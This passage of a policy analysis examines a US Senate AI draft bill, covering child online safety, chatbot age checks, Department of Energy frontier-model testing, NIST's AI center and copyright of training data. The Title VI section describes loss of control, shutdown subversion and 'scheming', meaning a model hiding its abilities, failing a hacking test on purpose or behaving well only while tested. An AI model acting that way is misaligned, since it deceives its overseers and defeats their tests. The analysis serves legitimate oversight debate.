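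Blackburn wrote the Kids Online Safety Act with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. The Senate passed an earlier version 91 to 3 in 2024 as part of a package, according to EDUCAUSE's *Senate Reintroduces Kids Online Safety Act*. It never became law, and the two senators reintroduced it in May 2025.

The title exempts nonprofits, schools, libraries, email services and most news sites. A site that offers only a chatbot, such as ChatGPT, would probably not be a "covered platform" either, because it does not mainly host users' posts.

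Title IV defines a minor as anyone under 17. The detailed safeguards apply only to users whom the platform "knows" to be minors, but the draft includes knowledge "fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances". For example, a platform whose advertising software had sorted a user into a group aged 13 to 16 would have trouble claiming that it did not know the user was a minor.

#### The duty of care

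Section 412 would require platforms to take reasonable care with "design features", meaning anything that encourages minors to use the platform more. Examples are endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications, rewards, in-game purchases and filters that alter a person's appearance. Platforms would have to prevent and mitigate the following harms to minors where the harm was foreseeable and the feature contributed to it:

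- eating disorders, substance use disorders and suicidal behavior;
- diagnosable depression and anxiety related to compulsive use;
- patterns of compulsive use;
- physical violence, and harassment severe enough to disrupt a minor's life;
- sexual exploitation and abuse;
- the distribution, sale or use of drugs, tobacco, alcohol or gambling;
- financial harm from unfair or deceptive practices.

A video app may breach its duty if it detects that a 15-year-old lingers on dieting clips and automatically plays her more extreme ones until she develops an eating disorder. But Section 412 does not require the app to stop her from searching for such clips herself.

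#### Safeguards, parental tools and feeds

Section 413 would require platforms to let known minors limit who can contact them, hide their personal data, restrict location sharing, turn off personalized recommendations and limit their time on the platform. The most protective settings would be the default unless a parent chose otherwise. A 16-year-old could presumably loosen them himself, since the draft gives parents control over these settings only for children under 13.

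Parents of any minor could view the settings, restrict purchases, and see and limit the total time spent. For children under 13, these tools would be on by default. Platforms would not have to show parents a minor's messages or search history.

A platform with more than 10 million monthly users in the United States would have 10 days to give a substantive answer to a report of harm to a minor. Smaller platforms would have 21 days, and any platform would have to act faster if a minor's safety was in imminent danger. Social platforms with more than 10 million monthly users would also have to publish a yearly report based on an independent audit.

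Section 432 would give adults a new right too. Any social platform that ranks posts using data people did not provide for that purpose would have to tell them so and let them switch to a feed that does not use that data. The alternative feed could still use the accounts someone follows, their search terms and their current location, but not their browsing history or guesses about their interests. Platforms could not charge people extra for switching.

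#### What the states could enforce

Section 419 lets state attorneys general enforce the safeguards, disclosures and audits, but not the duty of care. Under Section 432, only the FTC can enforce the choice-of-feed requirement. In the dieting example, a state could sue because the app left autoplay unrestricted by default for a user it knew was 15. Only the FTC could argue that the app had failed to take reasonable care to prevent her eating disorder. The title does not give her or her parents a right to sue. Enforcement of the duty of care, the broadest rule in Title IV, would therefore depend on the FTC's willingness to act.

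### Title V: the GUARD Act

Senator Josh Hawley introduced the GUARD Act with Blumenthal and three other senators on 28 October 2025. Parents whose children had killed or harmed themselves attended the announcement, according to *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025), from Hawley's office.

Title V would require everyone who uses a chatbot to have an account. When it took effect, companies would have to freeze existing accounts until each user had proved their age. They would also have to check new users at sign-up and recheck everyone periodically. Entering a birth date would not be enough. A company could ask for government identification or use another "commercially reasonable" method that reliably identifies adults.

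Companies would have to collect as little data as possible for these checks, encrypt it when sending it, and delete it when they no longer needed it. They could hire an outside firm to do the checking but could not transfer the data to "any other entity", so the outside firm would presumably have to collect the data itself.

Anyone the age check identified as under 18 would lose access to AI companions. The draft defines these as chatbots that give "adaptive, human-like responses" and whose design encourages or facilitates simulated friendship, emotional interaction or "therapeutic communication". Character.AI's fictional characters and a mental health chatbot for teenagers would clearly qualify. General assistants are harder to classify. OpenAI could argue that it designed ChatGPT to provide information, while the US attorney general could point out that it uses a conversational tone and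 discusses feelings. If a court agreed with the attorney general, minors would lose access to ChatGPT.

That definition would be worth a lot of money to the companies, which have already tried to influence similar definitions in the states. McQue (2026) reported in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies have pushed for state rules that exempt some of their main products.

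Every chatbot would have to disclose that it is not human, both at the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes. It could not claim to be a licensed professional, and it would have to regularly tell users to consult one for medical, legal, financial or psychological advice. These rules would also apply to conversations with adults.

Title V also makes it a crime to offer a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it "poses a risk" of drawing minors into sexually explicit conduct. A second crime applies the same standard to offering a chatbot that encourages suicide, self-injury or imminent violence, whatever the user's age. Each crime carries a fine of up to $100,000 per offense. The phrase "poses a risk" is troublingly vague, because developers can rarely guarantee that a determined user won't get sexual content from a general model.

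Breaking the rules on accounts, age checks, disclosures or companions would carry a separate civil penalty of up to $100,000 per violation. If a court counted each user as one violation, a company that let 1,000 minors use a companion could owe up to $100 million. Only the US attorney general could seek these penalties. State attorneys general could ask a court to stop the violation but could not seek money.

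### A 16-year-old and an adult

Suppose Leo, 16, and his aunt Ruth, 45, both use a social network, a general chatbot and a companion app. For the table, also assume that the general chatbot does not count as a companion.

| | Leo, 16 | Ruth, 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of age for the social network | Not required | Not required |
| Choice of feed | Can switch | Can switch |
| Settings on the social network | Most protective by default, if the network knows he is under 17 | No change |
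| Parental tools | His parents can view his settings and limit his time and purchases | None |
| General chatbot | Account, proof of age and a reminder every 30 minutes | The same |
| Companion app | Banned, even if his parents approve | Allowed after proof of age, with the same reminders |

Leo would notice the chatbot rules first, because the social network would have 18 months to prepare. When he turned 17, he would lose the network's special protections but would still have to wait another year to use the companion app. Ruth's accounts would stay frozen if she had no identification and the chatbot company offered no other way to prove her age.

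Section 422 provides that nothing in the Kids Online Safety Act requires a platform to verify ages or to collect age data it does not already collect. That provision limits only its own part of the draft, so it does not formally contradict Title V's age-verification requirement for chatbots. But both rules would apply to any social network with a built-in chatbot. Once Leo opened the chatbot, the network would have to verify his age. It would then know that he was 16 and would owe him Title IV's safeguards as well.

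Section 417 would require a study of whether phones and operating systems could verify age for all apps at once, with attention to privacy and accuracy. The timing is awkward because the report would be due a year after enactment, about six months after every chatbot company had to have its own age-verification system running.

### Evidence on minors and AI companions

Much of the public case for the ban rests on one survey. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) also reported that half of teenagers used companions regularly. The research organization NORC conducted the survey in April and May 2025 with 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, according to EMARKETER's *One-Third of Teens Use AI Companions for Social or Relational Purposes* (2025). Of these, 719 came from a randomly sampled panel and 341 from a non-random one, so the results are somewhat less certain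 than those of a fully random sample.

The headline figure of 72% is easy to misread. The survey defined companions as "digital friends or characters" to talk with at any time, which could include ChatGPT, according to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025). Robb, who worked on the survey, told Education Week (2025) that some teenagers might have confused companions with the language models behind them, but he thought the true number was probably still large. Only a third used companions for social or relational purposes, according to the title of EMARKETER's summary.

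A newer survey covers younger children and all kinds of AI. Common Sense Media (2026) found that 86% of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 used AI, and nearly a quarter used it every day. More than half of the children who used AI had asked it for advice about their health or body.

Neither usage figure is evidence of harm. Senator Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, conflated use with harm when he said that nearly three-quarters of young people were turning to chatbots "with alarming consequences". His statement appears in *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors*, published by Senator Hawley's office.

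The evidence of harm in the debate comes mainly from individual cases, such as the death of Megan Garcia's son. McQue reported on another, a Colorado girl named Juliana, who started using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. Chat records from such cases can show what a chatbot told a child, but not how common such conversations are or whether the child would have died anyway. Lonely or depressed teenagers may be more likely to seek out a companion chatbot, so researchers would have to follow similar teenagers who do and don't use them to separate cause from effect.

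This gap matters more for some parts of Title V than for others. Congress does not need a study of average effects to prohibit chatbots from encouraging children to kill themselves. A ban on all companions for all minors is harder to justify without such a study, because it would also end harmless or helpful conversations. *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), from the technology think tank ITIF, argues that most young people use companions as a tool for advice or practicing social skills and do not mistake them for friends. However, the usage surveys also do not establish that these conversations help.

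### Privacy, access and parental choice

The digital rights group EFF called the GUARD Act "an age-gating mandate" that could reach nearly every public chatbot. Part of the worry is that people could no longer ask chatbots sensitive questions anonymously. A user might, for example, have to ask about a miscarriage or a debt from an account that the company had linked to her driver's license. Title V's data rules would reduce the risk of a leak, but the company would still be able to identify her.

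Reason Foundation's *The GUARD Act would sacrifice privacy and parental rights* slightly overstates the requirement by describing it as identity verification for every American chatbot user, since a company could use a method that estimates age without establishing a name. But ITIF points out that the more accurate methods, such as ID checks, create greater privacy risks, and that young people can easily get around many of the others. A company facing a penalty of $100,000 per violation would have good reason to choose the ID check.

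Critics also object that the ban takes the decision away from parents. Instead of a ban, Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, recommends parental controls, transparency and safeguards against documented harms. She counts nearly 100 state chatbot safety bills and warns of a patchwork. Title V would do little to prevent one, because it leaves equally protective state laws in force. CEI's *The GUARD Act dis-GUARDs the First Amendment and competition* adds that large companies could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than smaller rivals.

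The sponsors reply that companies have not protected children voluntarily. They could add that parental controls only help children whose parents use them. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, more than 4 in 10 children said no parent or guardian had ever talked with them about AI safety. This is a reasonable argument for protective defaults, but it does not justify preventing a parent who has thought about it from giving permission.

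Hawley has done more than Blackburn to address the privacy objection. His substitute text for the stand-alone bill, the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026), requires accounts and age checks only for AI companions. It narrows the definition of a companion to a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction and also expresses attachment, engages with emotional disclosures, or presents itself as a character or sentient being. Companies could rely on age information from an app store, a phone's operating system or a credit card. The substitute drops the 30-minute reminder and raises the maximum fines to $250,000. Under this version, Ruth could use an ordinary chatbot without proving her age, but Leo's parents still could not approve his companion app. Nazzaro reported that the Senate Judiciary Committee advanced the bill unanimously.

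### The First Amendment

R Street Institute's *The GUARD Act Undermines the First Amendment and Parental Choice* argues that the age checks and the ban are unconstitutional. Minors have free-speech rights, and in 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling them violent video games, despite the state's argument that the games were harmful. Courts are also stricter with laws that single out speech for its content, which ITIF argues the GUARD Act does. The sponsors answer, in the findings of Hawley's substitute, that protecting children from companions is a "compelling governmental interest". The strictest constitutional test requires such an interest, but the government would also have to show that a narrower law would not work.

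The sponsors' best precedent is the Supreme Court's June 2025 decision upholding age checks on sexually explicit websites (NHPR, *Supreme Court allows Mississippi social media law to go into effect*, 2025). But minors have no constitutional right to see that material, whereas most of what Leo discusses with a companion chatbot would be lawful for him to read in a book.

#### Rulings on state laws

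Courts have split over state laws that extend age checks to social media. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, has challenged most of these laws. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce its law while the case continued. No justice dissented, but Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Allows Social Media Age Check Law for Now* (2025).

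In 2026 federal judges blocked two other laws, at least temporarily. One was Virginia's default limit of one hour a day for users under 16 (Kalau, *A federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement of Virginia's one-hour default limit*, 2026). In Nebraska, a judge blocked age checks and parental consent but left in place a dashboard that lets parents monitor an account (MediaPost, *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds*, 2026). In late August an appeals court revived NetChoice's effort to block a parental-consent law in Tennessee, Blackburn's own state (MediaPost, *Tech Group Can Seek To Block Tennessee Social Media Law, Court Says*, 2026).

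The states have done better in several recent appeals. In June 2026 a divided Sixth Circuit panel restored Ohio's requirement that children under 16 get a parent's consent to open an account. Judge Eric Clay called this "a marginal burden" that fit the problem of unsupervised use, according to CBS News' *Court orders Ohio restrictions on kids' use of social media restored*. The decision, *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (2026), is a weaker precedent than the result suggests because the other judge in the majority agreed only with the outcome and wrote separately. The legal scholar Calvert (2026), in *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal*, wants a higher court to overturn it. In Techdirt's posts by Masnick and Gellis, Masnick complains that the judges relied on horror stories and ignored evidence that social media's effects on children are mixed.

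In October the Eleventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, let Georgia enforce a law that requires age checks for all users and parental consent for those under 16. It did not decide that the law was constitutional. NetChoice had challenged the whole law, so it had to show that a substantial share of the law's applications were unconstitutional, but it had not even provided a full list of its members that the law covered (Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026)). The court also lifted an injunction against Florida's restrictions, according to Law360's *11th Circ. Says Fla. Can Enforce Social Media Teen Ban*.

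#### How Titles IV and V might fare

These rulings concern social media and adult sites, and it is unsettled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. The rulings are more encouraging for Title IV than for Title V. Title IV requires no age checks. It lets minors limit their time, whereas Virginia imposed a limit by default, and its parental tools reveal less than the Nebraska dashboard that survived.

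The duty of care is the part of Title IV most open to challenge. A recommendation system is a design feature, but its harm usually comes from the posts it recommends, which are speech. To address this objection, the sponsors added a clause in 2025 that stops the government from enforcing the duty based on users' viewpoints. A cautious platform might still hide every post about eating disorders, including posts by people who have recovered. The House removed the duty from its version in June 2026. Blackburn and Blumenthal responded that without it, technology companies would keep using children as "profit centers" (Senator Blackburn's office, *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act*, 2026).

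Title V would impose a heavier burden than the Ohio law, because parents could not consent and every adult would have to prove their age. Florida's law is a closer match, since it bars the youngest children from some platforms even if their parents approve, but that ban ends at 14. A challenger to Title V might also find it easier to avoid NetChoice's failure in Georgia, because it could list coding assistants, translation tools and research chatbots that would require an age check although they have nothing to do with companionship.

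If a court struck down only the age checks, the draft's severability clause would preserve the reminders and the two crimes. It would also preserve the companion ban, but the ban would apply to no one because it covers only users whom the age check has identified as minors.

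## Federal testing of the most powerful AI systems

Title VI of the March draft would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing program. They could not release a system without taking part, and violations would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The draft drops the December outline's rules for frontier developers, which leaves this program as its main protection against an AI system that causes a disaster or escapes human control.

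The title comes from the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced on 29 September 2025. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* contrasted the bill's mandatory testing with the voluntary commitments companies had made until then. The bill was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and in June 2026 LegisLetter's bill tracker page *S. 2938* still listed that referral as the latest action.

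Blackburn copied the duties and program in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill almost word for word. She left out the opening section explaining that the program was meant to give Congress empirical data for overseeing AI. She also headed this part of her bill "Risk-Based Framework for AI Systems", although a developer's duties depend on how much computing it used, not on how risky its system is.

### Which systems the program would cover

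An "advanced artificial intelligence system" is one trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations). The Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that in practice. At that rate, a developer with 100,000 of these chips would perform 4 × 10^19 operations per second and pass the threshold in about 29 days, while a university with 1,000 of them would need almost eight years.

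Companies rarely publish how much computing they used, so outsiders have to estimate it. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, used several times the threshold. Developers have since built larger clusters with faster chips, so the flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI very probably exceed the threshold in late 2026, though their smaller and cheaper models may not.

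Some cases would be hard to classify. California's SB 53 expressly counts the computing a developer uses for fine-tuning, but Title VI does not mention fine-tuning. A company could also train a small model on a large model's answers. The small model might be nearly as capable as the large one and still fall below the threshold, because Title VI has no rule for counting the computing used to produce those answers.

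A developer is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an advanced system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. Small companies are not exempt. If a start-up downloaded a free foreign model above the threshold and substantially modified it, the Department of Energy could ask for the original training data, which the start-up never had. Title VI makes no exception for information that a developer cannot get.

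The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of an advanced system, but it would not take effect until Congress approved it in a joint resolution, which becomes law in the same way as a bill. Most federal regulations, by contrast, take effect unless Congress or a court blocks them. The stricter procedure would stop the department from extending its power to smaller developers or correcting an outdated threshold without congressional approval.

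### What the tests would measure

The department would collect data on how likely each system is to be involved in an "adverse AI incident". The definition covers:

- loss of control;
- "scheming behavior";
- a risk that a foreign adversary, terrorist group or other enemy could turn the system into a weapon;
- a threat to critical infrastructure, such as the power grid;
- a significant erosion of "civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets".

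Attempts also count. The "and" in the last item seems to require damage to all three, so a system that only destroyed jobs might not qualify.

The bill defines loss of control very broadly. The definition covers subverting a shutdown mechanism and pursuing goals that the designers did not intend, but also any behavior contrary to an operator's instructions. Under a literal reading, a chatbot that writes 300 words when its operator asked for 200 has escaped control, and every system would meet the definition constantly. The last item on the list is a system that "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity". The word "otherwise" gives the department some basis for requiring serious harm in the other cases too. Without such a limit, the department's figures on loss of control would include so many trivial deviations that they would not mean much.

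Scheming behavior is a narrower term that means deceiving the system's designers or operators, for example by hiding what the system can do or trying to get around their oversight. A model that deliberately failed a test of its hacking skills would be scheming. This behavior could also make the department's other test results unreliable, because a model that recognized a test might behave well only until the test ended.

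Title VI defines "artificial superintelligence" as AI that has three characteristics or could easily be modified to have them: it can work autonomously for long periods toward broad objectives, it matches or exceeds human performance in most areas, and it can "potentially" change its own functions in ways that might plausibly escape human control. This is a low bar, since most people who use the term mean an AI far more capable than any human. Trump uses it even more loosely, as his preferred name for AI in general, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Title VI uses its definition to decide what the department must study, and does not ban the systems that meet it.

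### How the program would work

A company becomes a covered developer when it takes steps to start training a model that will pass the threshold. It then has to join the program and, on request, give the department anything needed for the program. That may include the model's code, its training data, the software that runs it, details of its design, and its weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it.

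The department would offer standardized, classified tests. Red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses, would try to get around Cedar's safeguards with the skill of sophisticated criminals or spies. "To the extent feasible", the department would also arrange independent outside assessments and "blind" evaluations. Title VI does not define blind evaluations, but presumably the evaluators would not know whose model they were testing. Cedar would receive a formal report on the risks and on safety measures. The department would also develop recommendations for containing the model and planning for emergencies, but it would not have to publish any of this.

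The department would also use the results to advise Congress. Within 360 days of enactment, it would have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight, including:

- standards, certification and licensing requirements;
- automated monitoring of AI chips and cloud computing;
- any new office, agency or funding that the system might need.

It would update the plan every year. If the program opened on its 90-day deadline, the first plan would draw on at most nine months of testing.

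If superintelligence seemed likely to arise, the department would have to propose ways to prevent or manage it, "including potential nationalization". Congress would have to pass another law before the department could take over a company, and the Constitution would require the government to pay the owners.

The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, but Title VI does not expressly end the ban on release with it. Read literally, the title would then stop anyone from releasing an advanced system, because developers could not take part in a program that no longer existed. The same problem would arise if the department opened the program late. A court would probably reject such an absurd result, and Congress could prevent it by adding a sentence.

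The penalty also needs work. Under Title VI, a violator "shall be fined not less than $1,000,000 per day", with no maximum. The title does not specify who would impose the fine or whether a violation is a crime. A year of violations would cost at least $365 million, an amount the largest companies could pay but most start-ups could not. The same daily minimum would apply to a company that secretly released a dangerous model and one that sent the department a file a day late.

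### Taking part is enough

Title VI does not require a system to pass the tests. Section 602 bars a developer from releasing a system only if the developer has failed to take part in the program or to hand over what the department requested. Blackburn's December outline went further and would have barred release until developers met the program's requirements.

Suppose the department finds that Cedar's model gives a beginner usable instructions for making a nerve agent. Cedar would receive a report and could release the model the next day without violating Title VI. It could apparently even release the model before the tests finished, as long as it had joined the program and answered every request.

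The department would still have some influence over a release. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) observed that the Hawley-Blumenthal bill gives the department no regulatory oversight, but called the bill "a de facto regulatory scheme" because developers must provide information or pay. Officials who disliked a model could keep asking for more material, and Title VI gives Cedar no procedure for challenging a request as unnecessary. Cedar could presumably go to court, but the daily fines might accumulate while it waited.

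Someone injured by the model could also use a bad report in a Title VII suit to argue that Cedar knew of the danger. But she would first have to get a copy, which would be difficult if the report was classified.

There is a reasonable case for collecting evidence before setting a pass mark, because the science of testing AI is young and a bad pass mark could block useful systems while letting dangerous ones through. But this does not justify leaving the department powerless when its tests uncover a grave and specific danger. Congress could give it an emergency power to delay release in such cases without making every developer wait for approval.

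### Systems that stay inside the company

Title VI defines "deploy" as releasing a system, selling it or otherwise providing access to it "outside the custody of the developer". A company that used a model only internally would not be deploying it, so the ban on release would not apply.

The phrase about custody creates a second problem. When people use a chatbot over the internet, its weights normally stay on the developer's servers, so a developer could argue that the system never left its custody. A court would probably rule that "provide access" covers customers. Otherwise the ban would exclude most commercial AI and apply mainly to developers who sell or give away their models' weights.

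The gap for internal use matters more in late 2026 than when Hawley and Blumenthal wrote the bill. ABC News described growing public anxiety over reports of out-of-control AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. An agent with internet access can break into someone else's computers while its developer is still testing it. A company could also use an unreleased model to help design the next one. Title VI requires the department to study "automated AI development capabilities", but the ban on release would not stop a company from using those capabilities internally.

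The duties to take part and hand over information would also cover internal models, because they apply to anyone who owns an advanced system for use in interstate or foreign commerce, whether or not they release it. A developer might argue that a model used only internally is not for use in commerce, but that would be hard to defend if the model wrote code for the company's products. The department could therefore ask to test Cedar's model months before its release, but if the results were alarming, it could only make recommendations.

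Extending the ban to internal use would be complicated because developers have to run a model to find out whether it is safe. Congress would have to distinguish testing a model under secure conditions from using it for real work.

### The voluntary center at NIST

Title IX would write the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) into law. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards. The center would help companies and agencies develop "voluntary best practices" for assessing AI systems. It would work with information that is public or that companies choose to provide, and it would gain no new enforcement powers.

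NIST and the Department of Energy would also jointly run an AI testing program that prioritizes security risks, such as a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks or help make biological weapons. Developers could volunteer their models, including those below the Title VI threshold. Under the draft, the Department of Energy would take part in two testing programs, one voluntary and one compulsory, with different secrecy rules. Title IX would require the Commerce Department to avoid duplicating the Department of Energy's research, but it does not specify how the two testing programs would divide the work.

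The rest of Title IX mostly promotes AI research. It would create prize competitions, identify 20 public datasets as priorities for federal investment, and have the government's auditors report on regulations that hold back innovation. It would also let NIST hire up to 30 technical experts under a special authority, up from 15.

#### What the center does now

The center began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI, and in 2026 renamed it again as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and no permanent leader. ABC News reported that one director lost the job within days of being hired in April and the next resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also the center's acting director.

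The center has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information on 12 October that three senior officials would move to the White House. They would work under Michael Kratsios, one of the two advisers Trump had asked for a legislative framework, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Critics told ABC News that the White House might soften findings to please the technology industry, while others thought being closer to Trump might bring the center more money.

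Some of the center's work still reaches the public through partners. On 28 October, the company Scale AI released DualChem, a test it developed with the center, consisting of 600 chemistry questions that could serve good or bad purposes. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale tested about 30 leading models, which answered about half of the questions accurately. The best model answered about 67% accurately. Models usually answered even when they recognized that a question might have a harmful use, so companies can't rely on a model to refuse whenever it notices a risk.

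Title IX would make the center harder to abolish, because a president cannot repeal a statute. But it would not require the center to publish its test results, and it would not stop the White House from supervising the staff informally.

#### Trump's voluntary testing

Trump set up another testing system in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). He told agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the models with other trusted partners. The order bars the government from using these provisions to require a license or approval for new models. The safety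 accord that Trump reached with companies in September is also voluntary.

| | Title VI | Title IX | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | Compulsory | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Systems | More than 10^26 training operations | No computing threshold | Models with advanced hacking ability, as judged by the NSA |
| Main testers | Department of Energy | NIST and the Department of Energy | NSA and other security agencies |
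| Company secrets | No confidentiality clause | Exempt from public-records requests | Access subject to confidentiality and security terms |
| Condition for release | Taking part | None | None |

Title VI is much further from Trump's approach than Title IX is, although it would not require approval of individual models either. Under the order, a company can decline an invitation without penalty.

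### Computing for outside researchers

Title X would give a permanent structure to the National AI Research Resource, a pilot program at the National Science Foundation that shares computing and data with researchers. Students and researchers at American universities and nonprofits could apply to use it, and so could some small businesses with federal funding. A "significant percentage" of the computing would go to projects on privacy, ethics, safety or similar subjects.

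MeriTalk described Title X of the act as creating a formal funding structure, but the amount of computing available would still depend on how much money Congress provided. That computing could help people outside the large companies check claims about AI safety, though they would have no right to examine those companies' unreleased models.

### Secrecy, capacity and an aging threshold

Developers have good reason to worry about handing over their weights. A copy on a government computer gives foreign spies another chance to steal a model that may have been very expensive to train. The March draft from Senator Blackburn's office protects confidential material that companies volunteer under Title IX, limiting access to the company and the center or NIST. It has no equivalent clause for the more sensitive material that Title VI would compel companies to provide.

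Other federal laws already forbid officials to leak trade secrets and exempt those secrets from public-records requests. The Department of Energy has also long guarded nuclear weapons secrets. These are good answers to the fear of disclosure, but theft remains a risk. The department could reduce that risk by testing models on the developers' own computers, which Title VI allows but does not require.

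Too much secrecy would prevent the public from judging whether the tests were any good. The administration finalized its framework for voluntary testing in August 2026 but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It later refused to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

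The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that under Trump's order the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch its errors. Title VI has a similar weakness because the department would both design and run the tests. The outside assessments in Title VI would help, but the department could skip them by deciding they were not feasible.

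It is also doubtful that the department could do all this work. The original bill contained no new funding, as Chemical Facility Security News noted, and Title VI contains none either. The department would have 90 days to open a program covering weapons, infrastructure, deception and loss of control. By comparison, Scale's partnership with the center took 20 months after its announcement to produce a first benchmark, which covers only chemistry.

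Supporters can reply that the department already has national laboratories with supercomputers and secure buildings. The Federation of American Scientists makes a similar case for using federally funded research centers to check the NSA's work, because they have the staff and facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money. Most of the department's laboratories are such centers. The laboratories could probably start testing for nuclear or chemical risks quickly, but testing whether a model is scheming requires different specialists, whom AI companies are also trying to hire.

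The threshold is simple to apply because a developer can estimate before training whether its model will exceed 10^26 operations, whereas nobody can measure a model's abilities until it exists. But computing is only a rough guide to ability, and it becomes less reliable as training methods improve. Suppose the computing needed for a given level of ability halves every year. A model that took 2 × 10^26 operations in 2026 would take only 5 × 10^25 in 2028, so a developer could build an equally dangerous model without joining the program. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI used less computing to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally less capable model.

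As chips become cheaper, the threshold would also cover more developers whose models were no longer unusual. Title VI does require the department's plan for Congress to account for more efficient training methods. A better rule would keep the threshold as a first filter and let the department add a model below it if there is evidence that it has dangerous abilities. Under the draft, the department would have to ask Congress for that power.

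## Copyright, digital replicas and the labelling of AI content

Four titles of the March draft address AI companies' use of people's writing, music, voices and faces. Title XV would end the companies' main legal defense for training on copyrighted works without permission. Title XIII would help copyright owners find out whether a company had trained on their work, and Title XIV covers machine-readable labels that record where digital content came from. Title XII would give everyone a federal right over realistic computer-generated copies of their voice and appearance.

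### Fair use and Title XV

In the United States, only the owner of a copyright may normally copy or adapt a work. Fair use is the main exception. To decide whether unauthorized copying was fair, a court weighs four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the original. Copying is more likely to be fair if it is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose, and less likely if the result replaces the original. For example, a critic may quote a novel in a review, but a school may not photocopy a whole textbook to avoid buying it. AI developers rely on fair use because they have to copy works to train on them.

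Under Section 1501 of the draft from Senator Blackburn's office, unauthorized copying or "computational processing" of copyrighted works to train, fine-tune or create AI "shall not constitute fair use", so courts would no longer weigh whether AI training qualifies. Copyright arises automatically when someone writes or records something original, so the rule would cover most recent material on the public web. It has no exception for research, so a linguist who trained a program on 5,000 recent novels to study how dialogue has changed would lose the defense just as OpenAI would.

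Under a separate rule, AI output that "reproduces or derives from" copyrighted works "constitutes infringement". Everything a model writes derives loosely from its training data, but a court would probably require the output to contain protected expression, because copyright does not cover facts, ideas or styles.

Even on that reading the rule is too broad. A student may copy two lines of a poem into an essay under fair use, but a chatbot that quoted the same lines for her would apparently infringe. The rule also does not mention permission, so a chatbot would infringe even if it gave a novelist an extract from her own book at her request. The next section of the draft, on derivative works such as translations and sequels, makes an exception for works the owner has authorized, and a court would presumably read the same exception into this rule.

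### What the courts have decided

No American court has gone as far as Title XV. The closest decision is *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, which the Third Circuit issued on 29 September 2026. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* described it as the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. ROSS, a start-up, built a legal search tool to compete with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and several passages from court opinions, graded by how well they answered it. The contractors took many of the questions from Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in an opinion. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and upheld the ruling against ROSS over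 2,243 headnotes.

ROSS had argued that its customers never saw the headnotes. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the court found the copying "minimally transformative, at best", because both companies used the headnotes to help researchers find law. ROSS could have written its questions from about ten million free court opinions, but it used the headnotes because that was easier. The court held that "ease is not a justification for copying."

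The ruling may not carry over to chatbots, because ROSS's system only returned passages from existing opinions and generated no new text. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, added that the headnotes were not very creative and that ROSS competed more directly with the copyright owner than Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI do. Still, copyright lawyers expect other courts to face arguments based on the ruling almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

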